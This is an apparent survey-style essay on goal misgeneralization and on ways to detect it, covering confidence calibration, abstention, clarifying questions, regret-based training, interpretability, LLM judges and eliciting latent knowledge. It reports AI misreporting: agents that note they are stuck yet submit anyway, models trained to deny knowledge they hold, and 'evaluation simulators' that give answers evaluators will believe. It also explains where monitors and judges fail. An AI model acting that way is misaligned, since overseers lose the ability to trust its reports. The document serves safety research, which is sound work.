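A single uncertainty score can't show which response is appropriate. If a user asks for Georgia's population and might mean the country, looking up the state's population again would only make the assistant more certain of the state's figure. None of the five sources of uncertainty is a wrong goal in the agent itself, and an agent with such a goal could have a clear instruction, correct facts and reliable tools.

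### Confidence at the first mistake

Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents can tell when a task is going badly. Two small open models had up to 50 steps to complete tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. A planner built into the simulation identified the steps that took the agent further from its goal.

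| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in that action | 86% | 84% |
| Success rate of runs with an error | 10% | 8% |
| Forecast minus actual success, first ten steps | −12 points | +30 points |
| Forecast minus actual success, last ten steps | +42 points | +83 points |

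Qwen's stated confidence averaged 86% at its first errors, so at most 29% of those errors can have had a stated confidence of 50% or less. A threshold at 50% would therefore have missed at least seven in ten of them. In about six out of ten runs with an error, the agent returned to where it had been before the error, but it usually ran out of steps before finishing.

The agents' forecasts were worst late in a run. An agent that is still working at step 45 of 50 is probably failing, since successful runs tend to finish early, but the forecasts didn't reflect this. A formula based only on the number of steps taken was better at telling successful runs from failing ones. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while the agents' own forecasts scored 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama, which is worse than guessing.

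Larger models can have the same problem. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model in the spring of 2026, 300 questions that it had to answer by searching for articles. It succeeded on 72%, but its forecasts of success were too high at every step, by about 25 percentage points early in a run and 61 late, though the late figure is based on only 13 measurements. Its forecasts still separated successes from failures better than the step count did on this task.

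The ALFWorld errors are capability failures, because the instruction stated the goal and the agent took a step away from it. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal gets less warning, because each step has the effect it expected. If an agent's stated confidence stays high through ordinary mistakes, there is little reason to expect it to fall when the goal itself is wrong.

### Do hedging words match internal signals?

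People often infer a model's confidence from phrases such as "I think" or "probably". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each phrase corresponds to a stable level of internal confidence in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. To measure a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they drew further answers from the model and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. For each phrase, they averaged this share over all the sentences containing it.

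Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the internal confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set of questions to another, the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all meant nearly the same level of confidence, so they conveyed little. A monitor that treats "perhaps" as an alarm would need a new threshold for each kind of task, and designers can't set one for a situation they haven't foreseen.

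A language model's hedging may not express doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model only on Classical Chinese texts. They measured its perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability, on descriptions of historical events. Average perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, so the model had some internal information about which events were real. But it used phrases of ignorance in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and in only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones.

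The model learned the formula from its training texts, in which court officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The difference in hedging rates comes from successive snapshots of one training run, so Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. They also found no sign that hedging expressed doubt in seven other small models, in English and Japanese. None of the eight had the later training that teaches chat assistants to admit ignorance.

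Such training can bring stated confidence closer to internal signals. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) converted the variation in a model's sampled answers into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating an uncertainty that matched it. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 42% to 7.2% on factual questions, and from 32% to 3.2% on school mathematics, which the training had not included. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and dates from 2024.

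The method can only teach a model to state doubt that its samples already contain. In the Georgia example, every sample gives 11 million, so the reward would favour a confident statement. The model's stated confidence would then closely match the internal signal, but neither would reveal the misreading.

### Answering questions that have no answer

An incomplete task tests whether a model recognises that it lacks information. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. A good response would ask for the weight or explain why it matters.

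The researchers compared two models trained to reason at length with versions of the same models that lacked this training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science, the focus of such training. When given more room to reason, they answered more accurately but generally abstained less. These models are now old, mostly from 2024.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) found the same pattern in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models were told that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was, but all the reasoning models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and worse than people did. The versions without reasoning training were generally better at abstaining than at answering.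 So reasoning training seems to make abstention worse in open models of this size, but neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct final answer and nothing for any other response. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and abstaining is worth 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess that is right with probability $p$ is worth $p - (1-p)c$, and guessing pays only when

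$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below one half. But this teaches it to respond to doubt about the answer. A model that is 95% sure that both its reading and its figure are right will answer unless $c$ exceeds 19.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their written reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. They used a different reward, which penalized any reasoning after the model had determined whether something was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, and the models could still answer complete questions.

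### Asking or assuming

Coding agents face the same choice with more at stake, since they can change files and running systems. In tests by Elfeki et al., each of the 300 tasks had three to five gaps. For example, one database task was to count the "quick" pit stops in motor races, with no definition of "quick". A simulated colleague supplied a missing detail only if the agent asked about it.

| Model | Gaps found, database tasks | Relevant questions, database tasks | Gaps found, software tasks | Relevant questions, software tasks |
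|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Most of the gaps showed up only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that checks its instructions only at the start will therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

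Higher stakes don't seem to make agents much more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used set-ups of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in live software. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction stated the aim, which system it referred to and how much damage a mistake could do, but kept the safe action the same. Agents often acted on the wrong system when the instruction didn't specify one clearly, and cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect.

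Agents can solve more software problems with missing details when one looks for the missing information while another writes the code. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this arrangement on real problems from which details had been removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the system solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

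The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports that the study's two-part system asked questions on 69% of the problems. It solved 76.9% of the rest, and an agent that couldn't ask solved almost the same share, 77.6%, so asking about those would have gained little. The figures imply that on the problems where the system did ask, the success rate rose from about 44% to 66%. Another model, Kimi K2.6, asked questions on 87% of the problems and asked nearly three times as many each time, but solved the same share overall.

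The single agent also tended to ask its questions later than the two-part system. It asked 44% of them late in the run, after it had committed to an approach, much as the CoinRun agent asked for help at the far wall. The two-part system asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages.

Researchers can also train agents to ask better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, rather than questions that only sound polite. In the Georgia example, if the assistant gives the state a 70% probability and the country 30%, asking which one the user means removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If it gives the state 99%, the same question removes only 0.08 bits. An agent that is sure of a wrong reading therefore expects to gain little by asking, as in the off-switch game.

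### A model that asked "What's 6?"

Asking questions is a learned behaviour, and it can misgeneralize like any other. Shah and colleagues had Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters, evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$. It was supposed to ask the user for the value of each unknown and then give the result. The model learned the task from ten example dialogues in its prompt, each with exactly two unknowns.

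The researchers then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, so it had not just learned to ask two questions. But when given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the reply, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. This behaviour fits the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. The ten examples were consistent with both that goal and the intended one.

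Gopher's question about the value of 6 almost certainly didn't come from doubt, so a clarifying question doesn't prove that a model is uncertain. An unnecessary question wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A model that has learned only from fully specified tasks could do more damage, because it may learn to start work without asking and then do so when an important detail is missing.

Training a model to ask questions therefore raises the same problem as training it to pursue a goal. Elfeki and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Training on either database or software tasks improved its questions on the other. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than a rule specific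 to one field.

The transfer between fields is good evidence that the model didn't just learn a narrow rule. But every task, in training and in the tests, had several missing details, just as every example for Gopher had two unknowns, so the model could have learned that something is always missing. The penalty discourages pointless questions, but asking still raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being useful. Tests on tasks with no missing details would show whether the trained model stops asking when it has no need to. Tsvilodub and colleagues guarded against this problem by making about 40% of their training questions answerable.

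### Not noticing and not reporting

An agent that fills a gap with an assumption may not have noticed the gap, or may have noticed it and not reported it. Elfeki and colleagues found both when they used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. On database tasks, 76–88% of the reasoning failures of OpenAI's models came from false beliefs, and letting the models ask for help changed little because they rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the problem more often. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues had also found reasoning models that expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

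A program that reads an agent's reasoning could stop the agent when the reasoning mentions a problem that the agent doesn't report. If the agent noticed the problem but left it out of its written reasoning, a probe might still detect it. If the agent never noticed the problem, neither method will find any doubt, and only information from outside the agent will help. An AI system might also knowingly act against what people want, in which case its uncertainty would give no warning.

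Goal misgeneralization is only one possible explanation for these failures. An agent that wrongly assumes a definition of "quick" may lack the skill to notice that the definition is missing, which would be a capability failure. Its training may also have rewarded lucky guesses on incomplete tasks, which would be faulty feedback. The failure is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense only if the training tasks were all complete and correctly scored, so that "finish the task" and "do what the user wants" called for the same behaviour.

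The models in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments often identified the missing information early, so an inability to notice it can't explain all of their failures. But to tell a misgeneralized goal from faulty feedback, we need to know which tasks a model trained on and how its developers scored them, and testing the finished model's behaviour can't show us that.

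## Checks that do not rely on the agent's own confidence

Some ways of detecting a wrong goal don't depend on the agent's doubt, so they can work even when it is certain of every move. Designers can search for situations where the agent scores badly, inspect its network, or have a separate judge compare its behaviour with a description of the intended goal.

### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

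A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may be sure of its moves, but it earns 0 on a level where it could have earned 10. This shortfall is its regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ as

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected score under the intended goal. The agent's confidence doesn't appear in the formula.

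Ordinary training tries to maximize the average score over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it ends with a policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. The first theorem says that if the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than $\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can fall within that margin. In use, where the share is $\beta$, the policy then misses the best possible score by more than $\beta C$. (Here $C$ is the loss that makes a level count as distinguishing.)

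Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the margin, but more than 0.45 in use. The theorem proves only that ordinary training can end with such a policy. It doesn't establish how often this happens, because it doesn't account for networks' tendency to learn some rules more readily than others.

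The alternative is to minimize worst-case regret. An adversary, another part of the training program, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary can raise the regret by choosing levels where the coin is out of place.

The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum will score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the minimum is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum, for example, has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, so its average regret over any mix is also at most 0.02. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound grows by the regret that no policy could avoid.

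An adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose a maze where walls cut off the cheese, because every policy scores zero there and so regret is zero. An adversary that looked for low scores would favour these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

### When distinguishing levels are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of "Keys and Chests". They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents without any such levels.

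Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent the problem, and in CoinRun 2% had been enough. Designers therefore can't assume that the share that worked in one game will work in another.

The simpler of two adversaries replayed the levels with the highest estimated regret it had found. The more advanced one also made small changes to those levels. In the corner game, every version of regret-based training avoided the wrong goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When a separate program solved each maze to find the best possible score, training with the more advanced adversary worked well in all three games, even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

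Such a program is rarely available outside simple games. The practical substitute is the agent's best score so far on a level minus its recent average. In Keys and Chests, the advanced adversary chose levels so poorly with this estimate that ordinary training did better. The estimate can be far too low when an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal, because the agent may never come close to the best possible score. Suppose the best possible score on a level with few chests is 2.5, but the agent averages 1.5 and has never earned more than 1.6. Its regret is 1.0, but the estimate is 0.1. An ordinary level where its best score is 6 and its average is 5.5 has an estimate of 0.5, so the adversary picks the ordinary level.

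*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), which continues the work on such estimates, notes that the agent is guaranteed to be able to solve every solvable level only once it and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy.

The adversary also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels. If training started with none and the adversary's changes couldn't create any, the agent still learned the wrong goal. When the changes could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner, the advanced adversary could keep the agent from learning the wrong goal even if training started with none.

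The designers don't have to know what the proxy goal is or which levels distinguish it from the intended goal, but they must be able to train the agent on such levels, perhaps in a simulator, and reward it correctly there. In CoinRun, the program rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever the coin is. But under the camera-based reward for grasping a ball, holding the claw in front of the ball has almost no regret, so the adversary would not detect the failure.

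### Predicting where to look

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape. How much each value rises depends on how readily the network learns that feature.

Suppose all values start at zero and shape counts three times as much as colour. Training on a red cross then gives a blue cross three quarters of the red cross's value and a red ring one quarter. A designer would expect the agent to prefer the blue cross to the red ring, and could test this before deployment.

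In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 adjustable numbers to 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million parameters. When they fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. But they studied one kind of network in one kind of maze, where the features that might matter are much easier to list than they would be for a software agent.

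When the agent is a language model, other language models can do some of the searching. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, a system in which an auditing model invents scenarios, simulates the results of tool use and holds long conversations with the model under test. Researchers specify which kinds of misbehaviour to test for, so a proxy goal that nobody has thought of may go untested.

### Finding the cheese inside a network

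*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* studies a network that fetches the cheese in some mazes and heads for the top right corner in others. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values mark the position of the cheese.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. The most probable move at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers could also often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing just one of 32,768 numbers.

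The channels alone would make a poor alarm. A program could read the cheese's position from them and warn when the mouse turned away from it, but designers who already know to check for cheese could have the program read the position from the screen instead.

A different measurement from the same study could have revealed the proxy goal. The study calculated how likely the mouse was to walk directly to each square of a maze, adjusting for distance. Squares near the route to the top right corner scored higher than others. Someone who saw a map of these probabilities before deployment could have suspected a bias towards the corner and moved the cheese to check.

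The researchers also predicted the mouse's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, and always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the fork, so a trigger could ask for help when the cheese was far from it, regardless of how sure the network was. But designers could fit such a model only if they already had thousands of examples with the cheese out of place.

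Reading an agent's plan could give an earlier warning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to decode a game-playing agent's planned route from its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recovered the goal's position and several planned moves from a language model navigating a grid. If a CoinRun agent planned in this way, a monitor might see that its route led past the coin in time to stop it. But the CoinRun policy may have no such plan, and Trinh and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may not even represent the coin.

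There is also evidence that goals can be hard to recognise inside a network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then tried to train a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier failed, and the paper argues that this is because very different weights can serve the same goal. This is consistent with the probe results, because probes read a network's activity as it responds to an input. But it suggests that a method for finding the goal in one network may not work on another.

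### Policies that people can read

A decision tree is easier to inspect because it chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, such as whether there is lava ahead.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a wrong rule this way in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Their agent received a list of objects and the distances between them. The tree showed that it chose its moves from the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then examined the opponent and found that the game makes it follow the ball with a slight delay. The positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99, so an agent could play well by watching that paddle.

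Standard neural-network agents had learned something similar. When the researchers made the enemy paddle invisible, the scores of both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. "Importance maps", a popular inspection method that highlights the parts of the screen that influence a network, had missed the problem. They had marked the ball and both paddles, so the network seemed to be using the right information. The maps show which objects influence a network, but not how the network uses them.

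After the researchers removed the enemy paddle from the list of objects, the agent learned to play with or without a visible opponent. This is good evidence that inspection can reveal a proxy nobody was looking for. It's weaker evidence about wrong goals, because an agent that can't see the paddle it relies on plays badly, which looks more like a capability failure than pursuit of a wrong goal.

In a second example, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trained a decision tree to cross a small grid with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree's rule was essentially to avoid lava and keep an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. The researchers could tell from reading the tree that it hadn't learned to find the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck,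 and retraining with random positions fixed this.

A person inspecting a CoinRun agent this way would only need to notice that none of the questions mentioned the coin. They wouldn't have to guess that the agent's goal was "go right".

The tree must match the policy that runs. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network and then converted it into a tree, which can introduce differences. The lava study trained its trees directly, and they averaged about 50 nodes, few enough to read. But Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that tree-based models have serious limitations with images and text. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the positions of objects from the game's memory, but no comparable list of objects exists for most of what a language-model agent does.

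For larger networks, people have to combine inspection with experiments. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of a Minecraft agent, researchers put a villager in brown clothing under the leaves of a tree. The agent attacked the villager as if chopping wood, and often killed it. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, although the agent may simply have mistaken the villager for a trunk.

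### A judge with its own description of the goal

A judge can compare what the agent does with a written description of what the designers want. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, to supervise a mouse in Langosco and colleagues' maze game. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't solve the mazes itself.

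The researchers first trained the maze agent for 50 million steps with the cheese in a region at the top right. They then showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour and asked how the training might lead to the wrong goal. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart, and it suggested moving the cheese. This is promising for finding situations that distinguish between possible goals, but the prompt asked directly about generalization, and GPT-4 may have read about the maze example, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022.

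Next, the researchers ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it for the last 25 million steps, back in the original mazes. They assumed that designers might be unable to change the training mazes or get the true reward in new ones.

The agent did better in the test for seven sizes of the training region, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, probably because the agent never encountered the cheese anywhere else while learning from the new reward. Even if the judge could identify the right goal, its reward could not favour that goal when both goals led to the same place. A judge that monitored the agent in use wouldn't have this limitation, because it would detect the mouse walking past the cheese.

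When GPT-4 compared two runs, it chose the second 56% of the time and the first 43%, although their order was irrelevant. The researchers therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Averaging removes this known bias, but it doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the goal.

Suppose a language model judges the assistant's answers to the 300 users who meant the country of Georgia but got the state's population. If the judge also assumes the user meant the state in 240 of those cases, it can catch at most 60 of the errors, however carefully it checks the figures. It would catch more with information that the assistant didn't use, such as the user's location or an earlier message.

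Many judges of language models assess one step at a time. That works well in mathematics, where a person or program can check each line. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that this success doesn't show that such judges can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Each step of a CoinRun agent's path may be sensible in itself, and only a judge that compares the path with the coin's position can see the mistake. A judge that makes this comparison only at the end of a run may be too late to prevent harm.

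### Asking the agent

If an agent with a wrong goal were honest, people could easily catch it by asking whether it had done what they wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that certain kinds of training can't guarantee honesty about "latent" facts, which the questioner can't observe directly. An example is whether a program contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

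The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's best guess. If an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its best guess is the correct answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty. But an agent can earn the same reward by giving whatever answer the evaluator would believe. The paper calls such an agent an "evaluation simulator".

One theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes. Suppose 2% of the programs in training contain a kind of bug that the engineer always misses. An honest agent that spots every bug agrees with the engineer on 98% of programs, while an evaluation simulator agrees on all of them. The simulator therefore gets more reward, so any agent that gets the most reward possible in training must be a simulator. If the engineer's errors were random, no agent could predict them, and honesty could still be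 the best policy.

The main theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, like the engineer who always labels code correctly until they misjudge some later example. If nothing in the training method favors one equally capable agent over another, it may then produce either the honest agent or the simulator, the same ambiguity as in the CoinRun levels.

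The theorem assumes that the agent performs optimally in training, that feedback depends only on things the evaluator can observe, and that agent and evaluator describe the world with the same variables. The first assumption is unrealistic for large systems, but dropping it doesn't remove the ambiguity. A more important assumption is that training doesn't favour any solution over others that get the same feedback. Real training does favour some solutions, such as simple ones, and it might happen to favour honest ones. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty based on feedback alone, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to favour honesty.

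A coding agent's answer to "Did you do what the user wanted?" is weak evidence in the cases that matter most. An evaluation simulator would answer yes whenever the user would be satisfied after looking at the work, even if the work contained a flaw the user couldn't see. It could be completely confident in that answer, because it may be certain what the user would think.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence which kind of agent training produces. It conditions the model on evaluators of varying quality during training, then aims to elicit the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. This may make honest answers more likely. But a model that learned to satisfy the best evaluator it had encountered would also fit the training data, so the method depends on the model generalizing from the evaluators it encountered to an ideal one.

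Researchers can also look for information that a model has but doesn't report. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective methods for uncovering these facts wrote the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

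*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On tests with secret-keeping models, it did better than earlier methods of reading activations, and on two of three tasks it matched or beat the best methods that used only the model's text. *AuditBench* (2026) made a broader comparison, with less favourable results. For one group of models with hidden behaviours, tools that read the network's internals raised an auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For another group they made little difference, and the best text-only tools did better overall.

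Researchers deliberately trained these secrets into all of the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results vary with how researchers implant a behaviour, and that success may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A misgeneralized goal arises naturally, and it may also be harder to find because the model may not be hiding it. A model that has always taken "Georgia" to mean the state isn't concealing another interpretation, so a tool that looks for concealed knowledge may find nothing.
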